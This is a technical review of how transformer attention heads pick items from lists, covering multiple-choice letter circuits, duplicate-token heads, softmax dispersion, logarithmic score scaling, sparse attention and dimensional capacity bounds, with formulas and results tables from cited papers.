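*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes a way to vary the number of items and the number of near matches separately. One of its tasks uses a list of N made-up words. The target is the only run of k neighboring words that meets k conditions in order, such as starting with one pair of letters and then ending with another. α controls how many other words meet one of the conditions without completing a run. With N = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.1, the list has nine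 such decoys for each condition. Filter heads search by meaning, so spelling is a poor test of them, but the same design would work with categories such as fruits and vehicles.

### Multiple choice brings position back

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and then connect it to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this second step in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The study was an early attempt to trace a circuit in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small.

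Some heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the final token to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend to the text of the correct option and copy information from it to the final token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. The model therefore selects an option by its content before the correct letter heads turn that choice into a letter.

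To see what these heads match on, the researchers collected queries and keys from 1,024 four-option questions, subtracted the averages and applied singular value decomposition. Three dimensions captured about 65 to 80% of the variation, and the heads worked just as well with only those three. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron.

The map in GPT-2 also has three dimensions, but here that number follows largely from the number of options. Four points, measured from their average, can span at most three dimensions. With ten options, the heads might use up to nine dimensions or crowd the labels together, but the study did not test this.

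The three dimensions might encode the order of the options or the letters themselves. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the model's performance. The heads therefore seem to use some of both, since a code for position in the list alone should have survived the change and a code for the letters alone should have failed completely. Changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference. Testing numbers as labels was uninformative because Chinchilla did badly with them anyway.

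Work on newer models suggests a similar sequence. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traced the choice of letter to attention in one to three middle layers of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models sometimes favored A to D at first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found that the line break after an option usually represents the option's content best, which makes sense because only a token after the option can take in all of its text.

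Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used those line breaks to trace how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose an option. Simple classifiers could predict from the activations at a line break whether the model would choose the option just before it. The question came first in these prompts, so this is expected if the models mark items as they read. Right after the last option, a classifier could also identify the chosen option's position. When the researchers shuffled the letters without moving the options, the classifier still identified the position but no longer the right letter. The letter could be read from the activations only close to the answer.

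Wong and colleagues changed the activations along the classifier's directions. This hardly changed the answer when done right after the last option, but had a strong effect at the final token. The early position signal may therefore be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the model may use it in a form that the classifier does not capture.

If models do convert a choice of content into a position and then a label, they could find the right item in a long numbered menu but give the wrong number because they represent its position imprecisely. Asking for the item's name instead of its number might avoid this problem. These multiple-choice experiments used four options, so they can't show whether the problem occurs in long menus. The filter heads' output doesn't resolve the question either, because it seems to carry both the selected item and its place in the list.

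### Has this word appeared before?

In the shopping lists, the relevant property is whether an object has already been repeated. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small detect this repetition. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) asked whether such heads run out of capacity as the number of different words in the text grows.

He compared them to Bloom filters, a compact way of recording which items belong to a set. A Bloom filter starts as a row of m zeros. To add an item, k fixed rules (hash functions) each pick a place in the row for it, and the filter changes those places to 1. To check an item later, the filter looks up the same places. A zero proves that the item was never added. If all are 1, the item was probably added, but other items may have set those places, and then the answer is a false positive. After n different items, the rate of false positives is about

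p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 64 places and one rule, the rate is 27% after 20 items and 94% after 180.

When a word was repeated, four heads in GPT-2 small attended to its earlier copy at least 50 times as strongly as they attended from a new word to a random earlier position. To measure false positives, Balogh added new words after a set of different tokens and counted how often a head gave the earlier tokens more than 10% of its attention. In his original experiment, head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) fitted the formula closely, with a capacity of 59 bits. But the sequences got longer as the number of different tokens increased, so he repeated the test with every sequence padded to 200 tokens.

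| Different tokens | Head 0.1 | Head 0.5 | Head 1.11 | Head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

Head 3.0 now had a false-positive rate of 100% even with five tokens, so Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends to earlier text in general. He attributed its original curve to the sequences getting longer. Head 1.11 still fitted the formula, with a capacity of only about five bits. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 showed no sign of filling up, although a 64-bit Bloom filter would have been nearly useless at 180 tokens.

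Several findings weaken the case against head 3.0. In a further check with 50 different tokens, its rate stayed at 100% as the length rose from 55 to 200 tokens, while the curve from the original experiment gives about 69% for 50 tokens, so length alone does not explain that curve. The measure is also crude, because attention weights add up to one and a head that finds no match must still attend to something. Three ordinary heads used as controls also scored 100%. In Merullo and colleagues' test, head 3.0's output did separate repeated tokens from new ones.

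Head 1.11's perfect fit means little, since three of its five values are 100% and the formula has two adjustable parameters to fit the other two. It is also unclear whether the padding came before or after the new words. Padding after them would have had no effect, because tokens in a transformer cannot attend to later ones. This uncertainty does not affect the results for heads 0.1 and 0.5, whose rates stayed low however many tokens came before.

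A transformer keeps a separate key for each earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, whereas a Bloom filter stores every item in the same row of bits. This advantage may explain the heads' results. Similar words are a bigger problem than limited memory. Balogh compared pairs of words by the cosine similarity of their input vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Head 0.5 gave false positives 37% of the time at a similarity of 0.9, as with "chapter" and "sections", and none at a similarity of 0.5, as with "chapter" and "trilogy". Longer lists are more likely to contain similar words, so they can cause errors even when the heads have no fixed limit.

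The results cover four small models and describe what the heads attend to, not how the weights produce that attention. They still help show where GPT-2 small fails on shopping lists. The model already does poorly with four candidates, but two heads in its first layer can tell new words from repeated ones after 180 different tokens. So the failure is more likely to come later, when the inhibition heads have to combine several repetitions into one pointer.

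## Does softmax attention weaken as candidates are added?

A mover head that receives a perfect pointer still has to turn it into attention on one item. Softmax makes this harder as the list grows, because every added candidate takes some weight away from the right one.

### How large a lead the right item needs

Suppose the right item's score is higher by D than the scores of n − 1 competitors, which are all equal. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the right item's exponential gives its weight:

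weight = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−D))

The right item keeps at least half of the weight as long as (n − 1) · e^(−D) is at most 1, so the gap D must be at least ln(n − 1). The required gap is about 2.2 for ten items, 4.6 for a hundred and 6.9 for a thousand, rising by about 2.3 each time the list gets ten times longer.

Veličković and colleagues measured how far apart scores are in practice. They gave Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, a code file of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the spread of each head's scores, meaning the highest score minus the lowest. The average was 5.69. If that whole spread separates the right item from every competitor, the formula gives these weights:

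| Items (n) | Weight on the right item |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 297 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

This is the best case for a spread of 5.69, because it assumes every competitor has the lowest score. Plausible competitors usually score higher and so take more weight. With ten items, the right item gets a weight of 0.45 if it scores 2 above each of the others, and 0.23 if it scores 1 above them.

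Ten items are therefore not too many for softmax itself. If a head's attention is badly diluted over a list of ten, its scores for the items differ by much less than the average spread. The cause is more likely to be a weak or badly aimed pointer, or items with similar keys, than the number of items.

Individual heads differ widely from the average. The narrowest spread in Gemma 2B was 2.28, at which the right item's best-case weight drops below one half at 11 items. The widest was 14.78, at which that weight could stay above one half up to about 2.6 million items. The measurement doesn't show which heads pick items from lists. The right item also shares attention with every other token the head can attend to, not just the other candidates. On the 4,000-token file, a head with the average spread could give any one token at most about 7% of its attention.

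A model can still answer correctly when the right item gets a low weight. In the row for 1,000 items, the right item has 23% of the weight and each competitor has less than 0.1%. If the competitors are 999 different words, the head still favors the right word over each of them, but more weakly than in a shorter list, so other heads can outweigh it more easily. A wrong answer is more likely when many competitors push the prediction towards the same wrong word.

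### The dispersion lemma

Veličković and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every weight must eventually shrink towards zero. Let all n scores lie between two fixed bounds, m and M. Let θ be the temperature, a positive number that divides the scores before softmax, so that a lower temperature makes attention sharper. Then every attention weight aᵢ satisfies

(1/n) · e^(−(M − m)/θ) ≤ aᵢ ≤ (1/n) · e^((M − m)/θ)

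The bounds follow from the softmax formula. The numerator is at most e^(M/θ). The denominator is a sum of n terms, each at least e^(m/θ), so it is at least n · e^(m/θ). Dividing the two gives the upper bound, and swapping m and M gives the lower one. The exponentials do not depend on n, so the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, even if the head ranks the items perfectly.

The lemma applies to a transformer only if the scores stay bounded however long the input is. Veličković and colleagues show that they do when the vocabulary is finite and the layers compute continuous functions. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of starting vectors. Continuous layers keep that set bounded, and attention only averages values, which cannot take it outside their range. The full list of assumptions is therefore:

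- The scores stay within fixed bounds as n grows, which follows from a finite vocabulary and continuous layers.
- The temperature is fixed and above zero.
- The head applies softmax to all the items, without a window or a shortlist.

Ordinary attention over a whole text meets these conditions, but the lemma is informative only for long inputs. For a spread of 5.69 and a temperature of 1, its upper bound on each attention weight is about 296/n, where n is the number of items. No weight can exceed 1, so the bound adds no constraint when there are fewer than 296 items, as in a list of 20.

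A model could postpone the problem by widening its spread, but that takes large query and key weights, which according to Veličković and colleagues encourage overfitting. Training may also do little to widen the spread, because a head's training signal nearly vanishes once its attention is sharp on the training inputs.

They also describe a case where dispersion must cause an error. A one-head model has to find the highest value in a list with one high-valued item and many copies of a lower-valued one. Once the attention weight on the high item is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, the head's output is the same as for a list containing only the lower item, so the model must get one of the two lists wrong.

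### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues observed dispersion in a small model with a single attention head, which they trained to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. They trained the model on sets of 5 to 16 items. The head's attention was sharp at those sizes but became close to uniform on very large sets.

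They then tried an adaptive temperature, which lowers θ when attention is too spread out. They measured this spread by the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when one item has all the weight and highest when all items have equal weight. On examples where the right item did not have the highest score, they searched for the temperature that gave that item the most weight, then fitted a curve that predicts this temperature from the entropy. The method never raises θ above 1 and leaves the trained parameters unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs, and guessing would score 10%.

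| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are statistically significant for 64 or more items, but the largest is only about four points. Veličković and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the adaptive temperature on 30 textbook algorithms, such as sorting, and this model beat the ordinary version on nearly all of them. They still call the method ad hoc and think research into architectures that rely less on softmax would be more worthwhile.

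The maximum-finding task separates list length from text length well, since each item is a single vector and there is no other text. But the top items also become more similar as the list grows. The two highest priorities in a set of n are on average 1/(n + 1) apart, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.0002 for 4,096. The head may therefore be choosing the wrong item, and a lower temperature would not help with that.

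### Spread-out attention or a wrong ranking?

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes three ways soft attention fails as inputs grow: dispersion, poor resolution and carried error.

He used the card game SET to isolate dispersion. Each card has several attributes, such as color and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, they are all the same or all different. The layer has to detect whether two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. Each candidate is a pair of table cards, so there are 28 candidates with 8 cards on the table, 1,128 with 48 and 66,066 with 364.

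Mohsenvand set the layer's weights by hand so that a pair completing a set always scores at least 1.5 higher than any other pair. With the ranking guaranteed, only the temperature can cause errors. The best temperature for 8 cards gave wrong answers from 48 cards on, and the best one for 32 cards failed from 256. He then let the temperature T fall as the number of pairs P grew:

1/T = ln(2P) / 1.5

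This version was right on every deal up to 364 cards, the largest size he tried. Dividing a gap of 1.5 by this temperature gives ln(2P), so each wrong pair has at most 1/(2P) of the right pair's weight, and all the wrong pairs together have at most half of it. If the temperature for 8 cards were used on a table of 48, the wrong pairs together could have up to 20 times the right pair's weight.

Trained layers failed in the same way. Six layers trained on tables of 8 cards were right on 72.0% of deals with 364 cards. When Mohsenvand ran them at zero temperature, which picks the highest score, they were right on 99.8%. They had learned to rank the pairs almost perfectly, but softmax also gave weight to lower-scoring pairs.

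Poor resolution means the scores themselves are slightly wrong. Mohsenvand trained 20 softmax networks on the maximum-finding task and found that each scored items from some classes slightly higher than items from other classes with the same priority. These offsets equaled 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. In a set of 16 items, the top two are typically 59 thousandths apart, so the offsets rarely matter and training does not remove them. In a set of 4,096 items, the top two are about 0.24 thousandths apart, and an item from a favored class often outscores the right one.

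Lowering the temperature to zero does not help in this case, because changing the temperature multiplies every score gap by the same positive number. This can widen the leading item's margin but cannot put another item in the lead. At zero temperature, the networks were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, and the class offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a point. Mohsenvand's networks scored up to 18.5 points below the published results for this task, so they are better evidence of the cause of the errors than of the exact accuracy. The same cause may explain why adaptive temperature helped so little on the largest sets.

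Similar candidates can cause the same failure in a short list, and crowding many pointers into a few dimensions could too. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) directly studies the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. For heads constructed with RoPE, it derives upper limits on this gap that are separate from the effect of softmax.

Networks that apply the same layer repeatedly carry errors from one round to the next. In a graph-search task, the right answer led by about 15 at the depths seen in training, but by only −0.6 to 4.4 at greater depths. A negative lead means the network chose a wrong answer. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers regardless of the list's length, so this failure matters less for picking a single item.

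Mohsenvand's layer finds the maximum by counting how many other items outrank each item and choosing the one with a count of zero. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it chose correctly in at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. But it stores a state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

### One fact in a growing text

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured how many tokens attention needs in nine open language models with up to 24 billion parameters. At every head and position, they kept only the N tokens with the highest attention weights and set the other weights to zero. The effective attention set size is the smallest N that keeps the rise in the model's average prediction loss within a chosen limit. On web texts of 1,024 tokens, with a limit of 5%,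 this size was 14 for Mistral-7B, 16 for Llama-3-8B and 226 for Gemma-7B.

To test competition between tokens, four of the models were given a question that depended on one fact in the prompt. The fact and the six possible answers stayed the same while the background text grew to about 4,000 tokens, which multiplied the number of competing tokens by roughly 110. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding text rather than candidates.

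On average across heads and models, the number of background tokens that received at least as much attention as a token of the fact rose 50-fold. The fact's total attention weight fell to 44% of its original value, and the share of its tokens among the top 64 fell by 64 percentage points. The models' accuracy fell by 10 to 23 points, although the smallest drop, for Llama-3-8B, could be due to chance.

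In Llama-3-8B, the chance that a given background token outranked a token of the fact fell from 44% to 17% as the text grew, so the heads did not become worse at comparing the fact with any one competitor. The fact still moved far down the ranking because there were so many more background tokens. If K of the text's L tokens are essential and each of the others has a chance p of outranking the weakest essential token, a head has to keep K + (L − K) · p tokens on average to include all the essential ones. This number grows with L unless p falls as fast as L grows.

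The effective attention set size also grew, from 32 to 316 tokens in Llama-3-8B and from 64 to 760 in Gemma-7B, but only from 32 to 64 in Qwen-2.5-7B. These sizes were measured with a fixed limit on how much the loss on the answer could rise.

However, these sizes depend heavily on whether the remaining weights are rescaled after tokens are removed. Without rescaling, the weights no longer add up to one, which weakens the head's output. When Mudarisov and colleagues divided the remaining weights by their sum, the number of tokens Gemma-7B needed on web text fell from 226 to 7. In the question-answering test, Gemma-7B needed 32 tokens and Qwen-2.5-7B needed 16, both without the background and with all of it, while Mistral-7B went from 8 to 16.

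Much of the apparent growth therefore came from keeping the output strong, not from having to read more tokens. For example, if a thousand tokens have the same value and equal weights, keeping only one leaves a head with a thousandth of its usual output, but rescaling restores it exactly. With a looser limit on the loss, though, the number of tokens Gemma-7B needed still grew from 8 to 32 with rescaling. All these counts are what it takes to match the full model, which was itself less accurate with more background.

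### Scaling the scores with log n

Since the required gap grows with the logarithm of n, one remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes this method, in which the model learns a constant b and multiplies every score by b · ln n. A gap of D becomes bD · ln n, so e^(−D) in the weight formula becomes n^(−bD), and

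weight ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − bD))

If bD is greater than 1, the right item's weight rises towards 1 as the list grows. If bD is less than 1, the weight falls towards zero, but more slowly than with ordinary softmax. With a gap of D = 3 and b = 0.43, the right item gets a weight of about 0.7 among ten items and 0.88 among a thousand. Ordinary softmax with the same gap also gives it about 0.7 among ten items, but only 0.02 among a thousand.

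This scaling is consistent with the dispersion lemma because the scaled scores are no longer bounded as n grows. It does not correct a wrong ranking, since it is only another way to lower the temperature.

Scaling the scores too strongly also causes problems. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified layer in which every token gives itself a score of 1 and every other token a score of ρ, and these scores are then multiplied by b · ln n. The layer's behavior changes abruptly at b = 1/(1 − ρ). Below that value, attention becomes nearly uniform on long inputs and the tokens' vectors become more alike. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer moves no information between positions.

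This threshold is the same condition, bD = 1, with the gap D equal to 1 − ρ. The threshold value of b is 2 when ρ is 0.5 and 10 when ρ is 0.9, so more similar tokens require more scaling. A single value of b may therefore be too weak for a list of close competitors and too strong elsewhere. The logarithmic scaling also depends on how the scores are modeled. If they are independent random draws from a bell curve, a factor proportional to √(ln n) is enough, because the highest of n draws rises as n grows.

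Some language models already scale attention in this way. Chen and colleagues list Qwen and SWAN-GPT, which use ln n, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context that they say uses (ln n)². In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model without scaling had limited success finding a hidden piece of text in inputs longer than its training inputs. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position worked best. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025), which adjusts scores by position with a related formula, reports that models could handle inputs at least 16 times as long as those in training.

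### Giving most tokens no weight at all

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so even irrelevant tokens add up. Sparse alternatives cut them off. The best-known family, α-entmax, computes the weights as

aᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. As α approaches 1, this becomes softmax. With α = 2, each weight is simply the score minus τ, or zero if that is negative.

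In the earlier softmax example, "textbook", "pear" and "pen" had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and "textbook" got a weight of 0.67. With α = 2, the threshold is 1 and "textbook" gets all the weight. Adding a thousand more objects with a score of 0 would not change this. Competitors do take some weight if they are close enough to the right item's score. If n − 1 competitors all trail it by the same gap D, and D is less than 1, the right item's weight is D + (1 − D)/n. With a gap of 0.5, this weight stays above one half as n grows, whereas under softmax it would fall towards zero.

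Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, proved that α-entmax can stay focused on inputs of any length, as long as the number of tokens above the threshold grows more slowly than the input. But α-entmax can also cut off too many tokens, so they developed ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, where δ is fixed and each head computes β and γ from the input. Each head can therefore learn to sharpen or soften its attention as the text grows.

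They compared the methods on a recall task, where small models trained on 64-token sequences had to find the values that belong to given keys. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether the models could find a single hidden item in longer texts. Both versions of α-entmax used α = 1.5.

| Method | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Hidden item, 16,000 tokens |
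|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with log n scaling | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |

Plain α-entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 16,384 tokens and hardly better on the hidden item, so zero weights alone are not enough. The improvement came from combining them with learned scaling, as ASEntmax does. Scaled softmax was still better at copying long sequences, and no method could sort sequences eight times as long as those in training. ASEntmax scored highest on a harder version of the hidden-item test, but reached only 25.4% at 8,000 tokens.

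A simpler way to get zero attention weights is to keep only the k highest-scoring tokens, for a fixed k. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over these tokens does not disperse, since at most k tokens share the weight. But the proof does not guarantee that the right token is among them. In the recall task of Vasylenko and colleagues, keeping the top 32 tokens gave 6.2% accuracy at four times the training length and 0% at 16 times.

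### Choosing among 10,000 documents

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested some of these remedies on a task where the number of candidates grows. They trained BlockSearch, a 600-million-parameter model, to take a question and a collection of documents and output the identifier of the document that answers the question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. Documents cannot attend to one another, and each starts at the same position, so adding documents does not increase any document's distance from the question.

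BlockSearch was compared with a conventional retriever built on the same base model. The retriever turns each document into a vector separately and picks the document whose vector best matches the question. It chooses without a softmax over the whole collection, so dispersion across documents cannot affect its choice. The table gives the share of web-search questions for which each system's first choice was right.

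| System | 500 documents | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| With log n scaling | 95.5% | 49.8% | 33.8% | 16.5% |
| With a shortlist of 256 documents | 96.0% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 18.8% |
| Conventional retriever | 95.5% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

(The paper's text gives 17.8% for log n scaling at 10,000 documents.)

Dispersion explains only part of the decline, since the retriever also falls from 95.5% to 20.2%. The larger collections are also harder because they contain more deceptively similar documents. Gollapudi and colleagues chose up to 24 of these for each question, and nearly all of them are missing from the collection of 500 but present in the collection of 10,000, so similarity rises with list length. The difference between BlockSearch and the retriever is better evidence of a problem with attention, and either remedy removes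 most of that difference.

Measurements inside BlockSearch fit this reading. In the layer where the model settles on the first digit of its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so information from wrong documents had replaced information from the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues also added a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head with no clear match write a weaker output. This raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only to 2.5%, because the constant does not make the right document stand out from the others.

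The ranking got worse too. At least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 98% of questions with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. (One row in the paper's main results table puts this measure near 100% at every size, which contradicts the rest of the paper.) Sharper attention in that layer alone could not have corrected the ranking, yet the shortlist raised accuracy to 18.8%. The model selects the shortlist a few layers earlier, so the heads in between no longer mix in thousands of irrelevant documents. In a deep model, dispersion in one layer may therefore produce a poor query in the next, which leads to a wrong ranking.

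Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model that Gollapudi and colleagues did not train for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same collections. Its internal activations are not public. The conventional retriever declined similarly, which suggests that the harder competitors could account for most of the drop.

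## How many items can a fixed number of heads or dimensions tell apart?

A head can choose well only if its query matches one key better than all the others, however sharp its attention is. Queries and keys have a limited number of dimensions (64 per head in GPT-2 small), so more candidates have to share the same space as the list grows. GPT-2's map of list positions starts to break up at around nine or ten objects, which could mean the space is full. Simple geometry helps check this.

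### What one direction can select

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector to the final token with strength a. In the simplest case, a head's score for item i becomes

scoreᵢ = bᵢ + a · cᵢ

where bᵢ is the item's score without steering and cᵢ measures how strongly its key responds to the steering direction.

If all the bᵢ are equal, the item with the largest cᵢ wins when a is positive, and the item with the smallest cᵢ wins when a is negative. The items in between never win, however strong the steering is. This matches what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2, where scaling a single component mainly selected the first or last object.

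Unequal starting scores can change this. If five items have c values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each item's starting score is −c²/2, the item whose c is closest to a always wins, so each item wins in turn as a rises from −2 to 2. A pattern like this could explain how Dai and colleagues stepped through most of a seven-item list along one direction in Llama2-7B.

With three steering directions, a and cᵢ become vectors with three entries, and their dot product replaces the multiplication. If the starting scores are equal, an item can win outright only if its cᵢ is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the cᵢ. Each corner has its own wedge-shaped region of steering values, and all the wedges meet at zero. Moving straight away from zero within a wedge widens the winner's lead. GPT-2's map for short lists also has wedges.

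If the items' keys are points on a circle, each one is a corner of the polygon they form, however many there are. Two dimensions are therefore enough, in principle, for a query to select any one of them. The practical limit comes from how narrow a range of query directions selects each item.

A real model is more complicated. GPT-2 applies layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a head reads it. Rescaling alone affects all the scores equally, so it cannot change which score is highest, but the model then adds fixed biases, whose influence relative to the signal depends on a. Layers between the steering and the head may also respond to the signal. The cᵢ also vary from prompt to prompt, and the GPT-2 map shows averages over 250 prompts, so its regions could have ragged edges even if every prompt had clean wedges.

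### Crowding on a circle

Suppose n keys of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, and a query of length 1 points exactly at one of them. That key scores 1 and its two neighbors score cos(2π/n), so the score gap is 1 − cos(2π/n), which shrinks as more keys crowd the circle.

| Items | Angle between neighbors | Score gap | Query length for a tenfold lead | Largest tolerable aiming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
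| 5 | 72° | 0.69 | 3.3 | 36° |
| 10 | 36° | 0.19 | 12 | 18° |
| 20 | 18° | 0.05 | 47 | 9° |

On long lists, the gap is about 20/n², so doubling the list cuts it to a quarter. The gap also grows in proportion to the query's length, and the fourth column gives the query length at which softmax gives the right item ten times the weight of either neighbor. But if the query's direction is off by more than half the angle between neighbors, a wrong item gets the most weight, however long the query is.

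Adding a third dimension lets keys sit much farther apart. With twelve keys at the corners of an icosahedron, neighboring keys are 63° apart, with a gap of 0.55, compared with 30° and 0.13 on a circle. Ten evenly spread positions would therefore be easy to tell apart in three dimensions. Since GPT-2's map breaks up at about that number, training may have spread the positions unevenly, or the map's three components may leave out directions that separate them.

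GPT-2's method of ruling objects out adds another difficulty. Evenly spaced keys on a circle add up to zero, so the signals to avoid all the other objects sum to a signal pointing at the one that is left. But an inhibition head writes a weighted average of these signals, not their sum. If it attends evenly to the n − 1 repeated objects, the resulting signal is n − 1 times weaker, and the gaps in the table would shrink to 0.17, 0.02 and 0.003.

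These numbers are only an illustration, because GPT-2's keys do not lie on a circle and its inhibition heads may not attend evenly. But the averaging is a problem in any number of dimensions. Even if all the keys were at right angles to each other, the gap would be 1/(n − 1). A head that searches directly for the right item, like the filter heads in Llama, avoids this loss.

### Why extra dimensions add so much room

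If every entry of each key is chosen at random to be +1 or −1, a key's dot product with itself is d, the number of dimensions. Its dot product with another random key is typically only about √d in size, because the contributions from matching and differing entries nearly cancel. Adler (2025) uses such keys in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* to show that a head can separate m items with a number of dimensions proportional to log m.

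A standard bound puts the chance that two random keys in d dimensions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 at no more than e^(−d/8). A set of n keys has about n²/2 pairs, so a set with no such pair must exist if n²/2 · e^(−d/8) is less than 1. This guarantees room for 77 keys in 64 dimensions, about 4,200 in 128 and 12.6 million in 256. Doubling the dimensions roughly squares the guaranteed number of keys. A single GPT-2 head has 64 dimensions, so it has room for far more than ten well-separated items.

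*Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by treating attention as recall from a Hopfield network, a type of associative memory. The keys are the stored patterns, and the query is a rough copy of one of them. The number of randomly placed patterns the network can store and recover grows exponentially with the dimension. This result applies to queries already close to the right pattern and does not address how a model computes such a query, which is the step that seems to fail when GPT-2 processes a short shopping list.

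In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) proved a related theorem that covers all the positions in a text at once. A head with fixed weights can approximate any pattern in which each token attends to only a few others, provided that its inputs can be chosen to suit the pattern. The number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but the constants are large. If each token has one target, which must get at least ten times the weight of any other token, the theorem requires about 5,500 dimensions to guarantee this pattern for a 3,000-token text. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the requirement grows than of how large a head has to be.

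### Tasks that narrow heads cannot do

Other theorems show that heads with few dimensions are weak at harder tasks than picking one item.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head with at least as many dimensions as the text has tokens can produce any attention pattern, with exact weights for every token, if the input vectors are linearly independent. With fewer dimensions, some combinations of inputs and patterns are impossible.

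The paper's example of an impossible case has two tokens and a head with one dimension. The tokens' vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are, so its scores for both tokens are equal and its attention is always split evenly between them, never 75% to one and 25% to the other.

Picking an item from a list requires much less, because only the final token has to attend to the right place, and the exact weights on the wrong items don't matter as long as they are small. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' theorem therefore does not imply that a head with 64 dimensions fails on lists of more than 64 items.

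Narrow heads also seem to reduce performance only modestly in practice. When the researchers divided the same number of dimensions in the language model BERT-large among 32 heads instead of 8, its F1 score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 90.9 to 90.5.

*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies a task closer to picking an item, in which the model is given a query point and N candidate points on a sphere in d dimensions and must return the candidate nearest to the query. One head with d dimensions can do this for any N, because the closer two points on a sphere are, the larger their dot product.

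Heads with only r dimensions do much worse, because each head compares the points along only r directions, while the difference that decides the answer can lie in any direction. To reach a relative squared error of ε, a single layer needs at least about (d/r)^(1/ε) of these heads. For very small errors, the number needed grows exponentially with d − r. Amsel and colleagues proved this for just two candidates, so the difficulty comes from comparing the points in every dimension, not from the length of the list.

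With two candidates, a random one-dimensional head picks the nearer point slightly more than half the time. A second layer can take a majority vote among many such heads, and the number of heads needed then grows only as a power of d. But Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with narrow heads can solve the task for every number of candidates N.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers to find the farthest point instead of the nearest, since each point is nearest to itself. One-layer models with 64 dimensions and 16 points failed with 128 heads of 32 dimensions each, but succeeded with full-width heads. In two-layer models, full-width heads stayed accurate as the number of points grew, while narrow heads became less accurate.

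*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) similarly reports that transformers of various sizes could not learn to fit a regression from examples in the prompt unless each head had nearly as many dimensions as the inputs.

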